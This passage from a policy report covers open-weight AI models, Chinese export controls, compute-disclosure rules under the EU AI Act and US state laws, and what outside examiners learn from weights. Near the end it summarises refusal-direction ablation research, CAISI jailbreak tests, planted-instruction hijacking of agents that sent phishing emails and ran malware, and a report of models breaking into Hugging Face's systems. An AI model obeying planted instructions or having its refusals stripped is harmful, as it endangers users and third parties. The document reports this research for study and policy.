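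Kimi K3 is a small test of whether Chinese companies release weights only because they are behind. Moonshot unveiled the model on July 16, and within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for web-interface coding, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. If being behind were the only reason to release weights, Moonshot might have reconsidered, but it uploaded them on July 27, a day ahead of schedule. However, leading one ranking is far from leading overall, and Moonshot had already promised the release. No Chinese company has yet had to decide whether to release the weights of the world's best model.

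Neither explanation fits Mistral well, because it resumed releasing weights in 2025 even though its nationality hadn't changed and its customers were much the same. Some companies decide whether to release weights model by model.

### China's debate over control

Webster concludes that the Chinese government wants both openness and control in AI and hasn't decided how to balance them. Xi's July speech set out four views on AI. The first was about openness, but the second was about making AI secure and controllable, and the speech ended with a call for better safeguards against loss of control. Many people took the speech as a promise that China would keep releasing weights, but Webster thinks they read too much into one line.

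Ten days before the speech, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. According to CNAS, the strictest option was to bar public release. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes a narrower idea of limiting foreign downloads of the weights while letting foreigners keep using the models as a service.

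Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would persuade Beijing to restrict releases, because the government already watches online platforms closely and running the largest models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He takes the risk of cyberattacks more seriously. A joint US and UK analysis found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. But an attacker also needs skill and computing power, and China was vulnerable to foreign hackers before these models existed. A demonstration that a model could help someone make a biological weapon might worry officials more, although they could respond by requiring stronger safeguards instead of banning releases.

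China also benefits from being somewhat behind. If powerful models turn out to be dangerous in some unexpected way, American companies will probably find out first, and the Chinese government will have time to block the next Chinese release. This advantage depends on the Americans noticing the danger and making it public, and it shrinks as Chinese models catch up.

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little. The engineer argued that hardly anyone has the computing power to use them in a way that would threaten China, and that the one country that does, the United States, already has stronger models. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because criminals may be able to rent the hardware and Zhipu has an interest in being allowed to keep publishing weights.

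Several Chinese legal scholars want different rules for different models. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers at a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court in May. Developers would only have to register basic models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and come under export controls. Developers would generally withhold the most sensitive technology or release it only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Either plan would require tests that can reliably sort models by danger, and CNAS warns that officials who misjudge a model can't recall it once it's released.

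On October 16, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, the controls would apply to companies that deploy models containing restricted technology abroad, but not to foreigners who use a model through an API, website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and the ministry promised simpler licensing for other open-source exports.

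That last promise suggests that some new releases would need a licence, even if it were easy to get. How many would need one depends on what counts as restricted technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from Chinese state media, says the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) adds that the draft covers the highest-ranked models. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), it would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities. Any strong coding model can find some vulnerabilities, so the draft could cover most leading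 models or hardly any, depending on how broadly it is interpreted.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download while the draft was out for comment, a period that ended on November 15. The exemption for public technology gives other developers a reason to release their models before the rules become final, though there is no evidence that Z.ai hurried its release for this reason.

Observers disagree about whether China will keep allowing open releases. Two weeks before the draft, Fedasiuk predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) that China's most powerful models were unlikely to stay freely downloadable. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the draft as a reminder that Beijing can cut off the supply, not as a decision to do so. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS takes a middle position in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, calling the draft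 a potential shift with consequences for the foreign governments and companies that rely on Chinese models. The draft fits the more cautious readings better, because it offers open releases simpler licensing, which a government that wanted to end them would be unlikely to do.

### American worries about dependence

In the United States, the debate is about whether Americans should rely on Chinese models. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on the strongest models could be losing to cheaper, open ones. By July, people in Washington were discussing whether to ban open-weight models from certain countries or require labels showing where a model came from.

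The US government has little power over weights that are already public. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models but exempting published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang say nothing has replaced it. A ban on Chinese models could still change what American companies and agencies use.

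Many American companies would prefer to compete in open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from July, compares open weights to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet and many military systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalizing open-weight models would let other countries take the lead in them. This argument is reasonable but incomplete. The United States is already behind in open-weight models without such rules, mainly because its leading companies earn more by keeping their weights private.

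Anthropic argues instead that the danger lies in China having powerful AI at all, regardless of whether the weights are open. On this view, the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military. This argument supports limiting China's access to chips more than it supports banning downloads. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers for customers, and chip controls slow those competitors down. Microsoft has commercial interests too, since it earns money by hosting other companies' models.

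### Export controls and training hardware

Chinese developers have an obvious reason to keep quiet about their chips. A company that says which chips it used, how many and where may help American officials find its supplier or write a rule to cut off its supply, even if the company did nothing illegal.

The United States has recently closed two such sources. According to Wing, on May 31, 2026, it began requiring licences for sales of restricted chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer is based. CNAS notes that on November 16 the United States released a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. Before this rule, a Chinese developer could rent time on chips in, for example, a Malaysian data center instead of importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centers that supply significant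 computing power to Chinese companies.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. If the sources are right, Moonshot depends heavily on these chips, and a detailed account of its hardware could put its suppliers at risk.

The evidence that developers hide hardware for this reason is so far circumstantial. Islam and Zaman found that DeepSeek stopped naming its chips in 2025, with V3.2. Neither of the 2026 rules can be the cause, because both came later. Earlier controls might be, but DeepSeek named Nvidia's H800 in its V3 report in December 2024, more than a year after the United States had restricted sales of that chip to China. DeepSeek said it had bought its chips legally, so it may have felt it had little to hide.

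American companies also withhold details about their hardware. OpenAI did so for GPT-4 in 2023, though it had no export-control reason to. A Chinese company might also have stayed silent without such a reason, so its silence is weak evidence that it broke any rule.

DeepSeek didn't name the chips it used for V4, but outsiders can still estimate the training compute because the company published the number of training tokens.

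Export controls may encourage some developers to disclose which chips they used. A developer that trains a leading model on Huawei chips has good reason to announce it, since this would impress its government and suggest that American controls had failed. If such announcements become common, readers may assume that a company that doesn't name its chips used Nvidia's. Few developers have released a major model since the November rule, so it is too early to judge the rule's effect.

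### Publicly funded models

Some public institutions in Europe and Asia publish both their models' weights and enough information to calculate the training compute. They don't depend on selling access, and they have to account for public money.

Apertus is the largest European example from a public institution. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss national supercomputing center released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. The rule of thumb gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the technical report's figure of about 6.7 × 10²⁴. EuroLLM-9B, which a group of European universities and companies trained with EU support, is much smaller. Its 9 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens give about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and its developers say they used 400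 H100 chips on a supercomputer in Barcelona.

In Japan, the National Institute of Informatics led the training of LLM-jp-3 172B, a 172-billion-parameter model, on 2.1 trillion tokens, which gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. AI Singapore, a government-funded program, published enough about its first 7-billion-parameter SEA-LION model for outsiders to check its training compute in two ways. The model was trained on 980 billion tokens, so the rule gives 4.1 × 10²² FLOP. Training took 22 days on 256 A100 chips, which could have done 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP in that time at peak speed. The training would therefore have used 27 percent of the peak, which is within the normal range.

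These developers can be open partly because they have few commercial secrets to protect. Training Apertus probably took less than a fifteenth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025, and no leading company would learn much from copying it.

Public projects that start from someone else's model can't always disclose their total training compute. When AI Singapore trained SEA-LION from scratch, it knew the total. Now that it is building on Qwen, it can publish the compute for its own additional training, but it relies on Alibaba to disclose the much larger amount used to train the original model.

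## What the law requires and who gets the information

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union, the United States, China or South Korea requires developers to publish a model's parameter count or training compute, or to release its weights. The EU comes closest, because its AI Act requires most developers to give both figures to regulators on request and to tell businesses that build on a model roughly how large it is. American state laws use training compute to define which developers they cover, but don't require those developers to state the figure.

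### What the public gets

The AI Act's documentation rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission includes any model that can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. EuroLLM-9B is just above that threshold, and AI Singapore's first SEA-LION model is below it.

According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers must publish a summary of the content they used to train each model. In the template for this summary, they give the amount of training text only as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Even with an exact token count, readers could not work out the training compute without the number of active parameters, which the summary leaves out.

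The European Commission's *Article 52* page says that the Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of all models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable models, and to keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list. A model's presence on it would suggest that the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but wouldn't prove it, because the Commission can also add models below that level. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that in September the Commission would not say which versions of the leading models are available in the EU.

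California has two relevant laws, SB 53 and AB 2013, both in force since January 2026. SB 53 covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that releases one must publish a report with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. None of these documents has to include a parameter count or compute figure. AB 2013 requires a summary of the training data, including the number of data points, which can be given as a general range.

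New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments have made it similar to SB 53, and it doesn't require developers to publish model size or training compute either.

### What European regulators get

Developers must also keep technical documentation for regulators. It covers the items listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, including training compute, training time and energy consumption. Developers have to hand it over only when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, asks for it. National authorities have to request it through the AI Office.

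The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form for this documentation. The precision of the figures depends on who receives them.

| Item | AI Office, on request | National authorities, on request | Businesses building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
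| Training compute | Two significant figures | Power of ten | Nothing |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip | Range of months | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

The form has no box for active parameters, but the AI Office can estimate them by dividing the compute by six times the number of training tokens. It can also check the compute figure against the chip-days. National authorities can't do either with much precision, but they get the energy figure in full. Energy use depends largely on how much work the chips did, so the authorities could use that figure to narrow down the compute.

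Companies' answers may not be comparable. The Commission can prescribe a method for measuring compute and energy, but until it does, developers choose their own method and describe it. A developer that can't estimate its energy use because a cloud company won't share the data may write "N/A" and state what is missing.

Companies that don't sign the Code have the same legal duties, but must show the Commission that they meet them in other ways. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers have until August 2, 2027, to make models that were on the EU market before August 2025 comply, so the AI Office may have to wait until then for full documentation of models such as GPT-4o.

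### The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP falls under stricter rules. The Act presumes that it is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

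The developer must also notify the Commission without being asked, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate total compute before the main training run, since they have to reserve chips in advance. A company planning a run that will cross the threshold should therefore notify the Commission before the run starts. The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method.

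A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the compute used to train it. A developer just above the compute threshold may have a good case, because the largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than ten times that amount. The developer has to provide the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none.

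The guidelines also settle several disputes, at least for the EU, over what counts as training compute. Developers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discarded. If a model writes 100 examples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, nor do failed experiments, safety tests, or training reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning. Training the teacher model in distillation doesn't count either. But a developer who merges existing models must include the compute used to train them. Ten merged models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would apparently count as 10²⁶, although Erben and colleagues had proposed counting only the largest.

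The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, so developers have good reason to follow them.

### The open-source exemption

Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation for regulators or businesses. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. They must not charge for it. They still have to publish the summary of training content and follow EU copyright law.

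The Act's standard for "open source" is weaker than the Open Source Initiative's because it doesn't require developers to release the training code, but it still excludes some open-weight models. Grok 2 probably wouldn't qualify because xAI forbids using it to train other large models. Kimi K3 probably wouldn't either, because large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot AI.

The public can count an exempt model's parameters, but the developer doesn't have to tell anyone how much compute it used, and the AI Office has no standing right to the documents that would contain that figure. The lack of a compute figure matters little for a small model.

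The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so whether a developer qualifies can depend on a figure only the developer knows. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rule of thumb gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, 3 percent below the threshold. This leaves out post-training and the computation that relates tokens to one another, both of which count. Training the specialist models that DeepSeek distilled into V4 doesn't count, but the rest of the post-training and the token computation probably put the model over the threshold. If so, DeepSeek must notify the Commission and provide full documentation, even though anyone can download the model.

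### What regulators elsewhere get

The US government briefly had a right to some of this information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report who held the weights, how they protected them, and how the model performed in safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

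Congress has not replaced it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, but it had not become law by early December 2026. The bill would let the Department of Energy demand the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with details of how the developer trained it. Those powers would go well beyond the EU's documentation rules.

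Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious safety incidents. Large developers also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. Neither the reports nor the summaries have to include a compute figure. The law counts later training toward its compute threshold for frontier models, as the Chinese legal commentary in 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out. A model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model. The same commentary notes that the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act explicitly covers the development of models as well as their release. But the main disclosure duties in these state laws begin only when a developer deploys a model.

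China has no compute threshold of this kind. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the public there have had to assess the services' safety and register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Most of the review concerns the model's possible outputs and the sources of its training data. Chinese lawyers who prepare these filings describe a form that also covers the architecture, the computing resources used for training, and the amount of training text. If they are right, the regulator gets much of what it needs to estimate a model's training compute. The public lists of registered services include names, companies and registration numbers, but not model sizes. Companies don't need to register models they use only for research.

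South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its strictest safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP that also meet other criteria. Developers of these models must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but they don't have to publish the results. The law allows fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, but the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

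### What business customers get

Under the AI Act, only businesses that build a model into their own AI system are entitled to information about the model. A company that sells a legal assistant based on Claude qualifies, but a law firm that pays for Claude subscriptions does not.

Developers must give these businesses the items on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page without waiting for a request. The list includes the model's architecture, its number of parameters, its maximum input size and the kinds of data used in training. It doesn't include training compute or energy, which these businesses rarely need.

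The Annex lists "number of parameters", but under the Code a developer only has to tick one of eight boxes, each for a size range. The first seven ranges end at 500 million, 5 billion, 15 billion, 50 billion, 100 billion, 500 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and the last box is for anything larger. A business could argue that a range is less than the law requires, and a developer could reply that Article 53 protects trade secrets. No court has settled the point, and the Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

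The top box is the least informative. Published estimates for GPT-5.5 range from 1.5 to 9.7 trillion parameters and all fall in it, so ticking it would rule out a small model but not show which estimate was closest. It also doesn't give the number of active parameters, so a customer can't use it to calculate what the model costs to run.

Businesses can ask for more information if they need it to understand the model's abilities and limits or to meet their own legal duties. Signatories of the Code must normally answer within 14 days. A business that thinks a developer has withheld something can complain to the AI Office through a separate channel. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes this channel, along with new tools for whistleblowers and the general public. Outside the EU, customers mostly depend on their contracts.

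### One model in six jurisdictions

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $10 billion trains a closed-weight model with 2 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. It uses 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. The run passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about three days, reaches 10²⁶ after 29 days, and ends after 58 days at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

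The company signs the EU's Code and starts selling access to the model around the world in December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | The public | Regulators | Businesses building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Summary of training content, with "over 10 trillion tokens" of text. The model's name, once the Commission publishes its list | Notice to the Commission, probably before training starts, with the figure 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On request, 2.0 trillion parameters, 5.8 million chip-days (which the company may round to 6 million) and the energy used | Architecture and "over 1 trillion" parameters. No compute |
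| US, federal | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| California | Safety framework, release report with a summary of risk assessments, and summary of training data. No size or compute | Serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use. No size or compute | Only what is public |
| New York | Nothing until January 1, 2027, then much the same as California | Nothing until January 1, 2027, then serious incidents, within 72 hours | Only what is public |
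| China (if the company offers the service to the public there) | Name and registration number | Registration file, which reportedly covers architecture, computing resources and the amount of data | Nothing on size or compute |
| South Korea | No size or compute | Results of risk assessment and mitigation, if the model meets the other criteria | Nothing on size or compute |

The "nothing" in the federal row refers only to these AI-specific disclosures. A listed company must still tell investors about important risks and spending, but it can do that without describing any one model.

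If the company released the weights under an open-source licence, its EU duties would hardly change, because the model's training compute is 20 times the threshold for systemic risk. The public could count the model's 2 trillion parameters but still couldn't look up its training compute.

The legal position is less certain if a company trains a model and keeps it for its own use. The AI Act doesn't apply to models used only for research and development before they reach the market, which the commentary in 虎嗅网 calls a structural gap. The Commission narrows this gap by expecting notice before training ends and by treating a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a service it sells. A model that only helps the company do research might still be exempt. Companies keep some of the most powerful models internal for months before anyone outside can use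 them.

### Enforcing a threshold that only the developer can measure

When a law uses a compute threshold, the developer calculates its own training compute and decides whether the law applies, whereas police can enforce a speed limit by measuring a car's speed themselves.

The EU allows an estimate to be off by up to 30 percent. A developer that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, so it can be over the threshold and honestly report that it is under. A dishonest developer could lower its figure further by leaving out some of its synthetic data or calling part of the training an experiment, and outside estimates are too rough to reveal a discrepancy of 10 or 20 percent.

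Outside estimates may also fail to show whether a model exceeds a higher threshold. The example model's compute is so far above 10²⁵ that the company could hardly deny exceeding that threshold, but it is only twice California's threshold. If an outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁶ might be wrong by a factor of three, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁶, so the estimate couldn't prove that SB 53 applies. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation but receives no routine report of compute, and would probably have to learn from an employee or a lawsuit that a developer had wrongly treated itself as exempt.

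The AI Office is in a better position because it can ask for the records. To hide half of the 5.8 million chip-days in the example, a company would need false figures for chips, time and energy that agreed with one another and with its cloud bills. A small discrepancy would be much easier to hide.

The penalties also give companies a reason to be truthful, because the Commission can fine a developer for giving false information as well as for breaking the underlying rules. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission can also order a model off the market, and if a developer fails to notify it, it can itself classify the model as a systemic risk.

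So far the AI Office has mostly used milder methods. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. More than 30 developers received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission has not published the full list.

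The AI Office also has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. That is about one person for each developer that received a request, and they have to examine safety tests and incidents as well as compute figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarized the criticism that the Commission faced by October over the pace and resources of enforcement.

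Distillation creates a loophole that better auditing would not close. A company could train a teacher model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, never release it, and distill it into a student that stays below the EU's threshold. The company would have followed every rule and still released a model with some of the abilities of a much larger one.

The Commission's remedy is to designate the student model based on its capabilities. Its research service has studied how to do this, and a collection of reports from the European Commission (2025) considers capabilities and the number of people a model reaches as alternatives to compute. Both take longer to assess than compute, which the developer can calculate before training. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure, not just raise the number. This seems right for compute, which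 helps regulators decide which developers to question first but is a poor basis for ignoring the others.

### Confidential reporting or publication

The main argument for confidential reporting is that it can give regulators more detail. A developer that would never publish its chip-days or token count may give them to an office legally bound to protect trade secrets. The AI Office needs those details to check a compute figure, while most of the public doesn't need them. Companies would fight harder against a law that required publication, so it would probably end up requiring vaguer or fewer numbers.

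Confidentiality also keeps the figures from competitors, which matters more for training tokens than for total parameters.

The case against relying on regulators alone is that the public can't tell whether they are doing their work. If the AI Office accepts a false figure, or never asks for one, nobody outside will know. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained this summer that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Although this case involved a break-in rather than a compute figure, it showed that the regulator isn't always the first to know.

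If developers published these figures, many people could check them. Researchers could compare a developer's number with its chip purchases, its energy use and its models' test scores, and former employees would notice if it was wrong. Bommasani and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify", in which companies publish information about their systems and independent parties test it. Publication would also inform countries whose regulators have no right to ask for the figures. Currently, EU officials can learn the size of an American company's model, but members of the US Congress can't.

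Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that access to documents isn't enough even for the regulator. Developers decide what counts as safe, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and they are not required to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices so that outsiders can compare them. Publishing compute figures would not help outsiders make this comparison, because two companies can train models with the same compute and test them to very different standards.

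Developers can combine the two approaches by giving the regulator exact figures and publishing rounded ones. The Code's form already includes rounded figures, with a range for the parameter count and a power of ten for compute. Publishing "over 1 trillion parameters" and "10²⁶ FLOP" would do the company in the example very little harm, since competitors could probably guess as much. It would also let outsiders notice if a model was missing from the Commission's list. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing their documentation, in whole or in part, but leaves the decision to them.

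## What disclosure changes for outside examiners

People outside a company examine its AI models to answer questions such as whether a model could help a hacker or how much electricity its training used. They can answer some of these questions with the parameter count, the training compute or the weights. The table shows what an examiner can learn from each alone.

| Question | Parameter count | Training compute | Weights |
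|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Rough guess | Rough guess | Yes, through testing |
| Did the developer find better methods or just scale up? | Partly | Mostly | Size only |
| Is the model above a legal compute threshold? | No | Yes | No |
| How much energy did training use? | No | Roughly | No |
| How much energy does an answer use? | Roughly, from the active count | No | Yes, through measurement |
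| How does the model work internally? | No | No | Partly, through experiments |
| Did the training data include the test questions? | No | No | Sometimes |

Outsiders can also test what a model does through an API, so they don't need any of the three for the first question.

### Better methods or greater scale

When a closed-weight model beats an open-weight one, nobody outside the company knows whether it has better methods, better data or just more parameters. Nikolić considers this the main drawback of secrecy about size. If two models score about the same, the smaller one is better engineered and usually cheaper to run, but customers and researchers can't tell which is smaller.

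Outside examiners who know a model's training compute can estimate how much of its improvement came from better methods. Researchers often measure progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Suppose a company's new model does as well as its old methods would have done with nine times the previous model's compute. If the company did use nine times as much, its methods haven't improved. If it used three times as much, better methods account for the other factor of three.

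Forecasts of AI progress depend on how much of a model's improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods. A company can't increase its compute without more chips, electricity and money, and outsiders can follow all three to some extent. They have much less idea how long methods will keep improving.

Outside examiners don't need exact figures. Nikolić points out that the difference between 30 and 32 billion parameters hardly matters in practice, but a gap of 40 percent or more does matter. One significant figure would often be enough, unless the model is close to a legal threshold.

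Outsiders can measure the pace of AI progress without knowing how large the models are. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted results that had been held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to models that reason before answering. Test results alone don't show how much of such a gain came from extra compute.

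### Energy

Outsiders can turn training compute into a rough energy figure by working out how long the chips ran:

energy ≈ training compute ÷ speed per chip × power per chip

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100 chips that averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. That comes to about 26 million chip-hours, which would have used 18.5 million kilowatt-hours at the H100's rated 700 watts. Meta's model card gives 30.84 million chip-hours, or 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, so the estimate from compute is about 14 percent too low. Neither energy figure includes cooling or the rest of the data center.

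Outsiders can also use chip-hours to check a company's emissions figure. The 7.38 million chip-hours that Meta reported for Llama 4 come to about 5.2 million kilowatt-hours. Meta estimated emissions of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 0.39 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the average for American electricity. The chip-hours and emissions figures are therefore consistent, though Meta probably calculated one from the other.

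Outside examiners can estimate emissions from compute much less precisely when they don't know the source of the electricity. AI21 Labs gave its energy use for Jurassic-2 to within about a third but put the emissions at anywhere from 2 to 300 tons, as Wan and colleagues note. The high end fits an ordinary power grid, and the low end fits electricity that is almost carbon-free.

For everyday use, the number of active parameters matters more. A model with 100 billion of them needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to generate 1,000 tokens. A 700-watt chip running at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would do that in two-thirds of a second and use 0.13 watt-hours. Actual energy use is higher.

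In 2025 Google said the median text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, and Sam Altman said the average ChatGPT query used 0.34. Both figures are plausible, but neither company disclosed the size of its models, so outsiders couldn't verify the figures or tell how they would change with a larger model.

### What researchers do with open weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can run experiments that its developer never planned or approved. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts more than 250 papers whose research required model weights into seven types of work, from retraining to studying a model's internals. Because the center chose papers that used weights, the study shows how varied this work is but not what share of AI research depends on it.

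Andy Arditi and colleagues ran one of the best-known experiments of this kind in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They gave harmful and harmless requests to 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, recorded the models' internal numbers for each request, and calculated the average difference between the two groups. Removing that difference from the computation mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

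The experiment showed how shallow these models' safety training was, which helps anyone trying to improve it, but it also gave everyone a cheap way to remove that training.

Examiners with access to a model's weights can also expose a misleading test score. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo models generally gained little or nothing from such training.

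Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025) found a likely reason in *Reasoning or Memorization?* Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest exactly for 54.6 percent of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8 percent. Qwen completed none of the problems in a set published after its release. It had almost certainly seen many of the test questions in training, and the random rewards may have mostly drawn out what it had memorized.

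Weights provide limited evidence of overlap between training data and tests. A model that can't complete a test question may still have trained on it, or on a reworded copy. Parameter counts and compute figures don't help determine whether it did. Only the developer can compare its full training data with the test questions, and Wan and colleagues found that none of the thirteen companies in the 2025 index adequately disclosed the overlap. They add that companies often described their evaluations in too little detail for anyone else to repeat them.

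### Government tests of Chinese models

The US government's CAISI has used open weights to test Chinese models that their developers did not submit for review. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all of them and solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks.

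The differences in security were larger. When the testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also ran the models as agents and planted malicious instructions in the material they handled. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

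CAISI later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model up to then, though still behind the leading American ones. It also found the model's answers much more censored in Chinese than in English. The eight-month lag described earlier is an estimate from CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win, so readers have reason to be wary of its choice of tests and comparisons. Because the weights are open, a laboratory outside the United States can check CAISI's results by downloading the same files and repeating any test whose questions are public. DeepSeek also could not stop CAISI from publishing the 94 percent figure or require cuts beforehand.

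None of these tests required a compute figure, but CAISI needed the developers' cooperation when it tested closed-weight models such as Claude Mythos Preview with some safeguards off.

### The terms for examining closed-weight models

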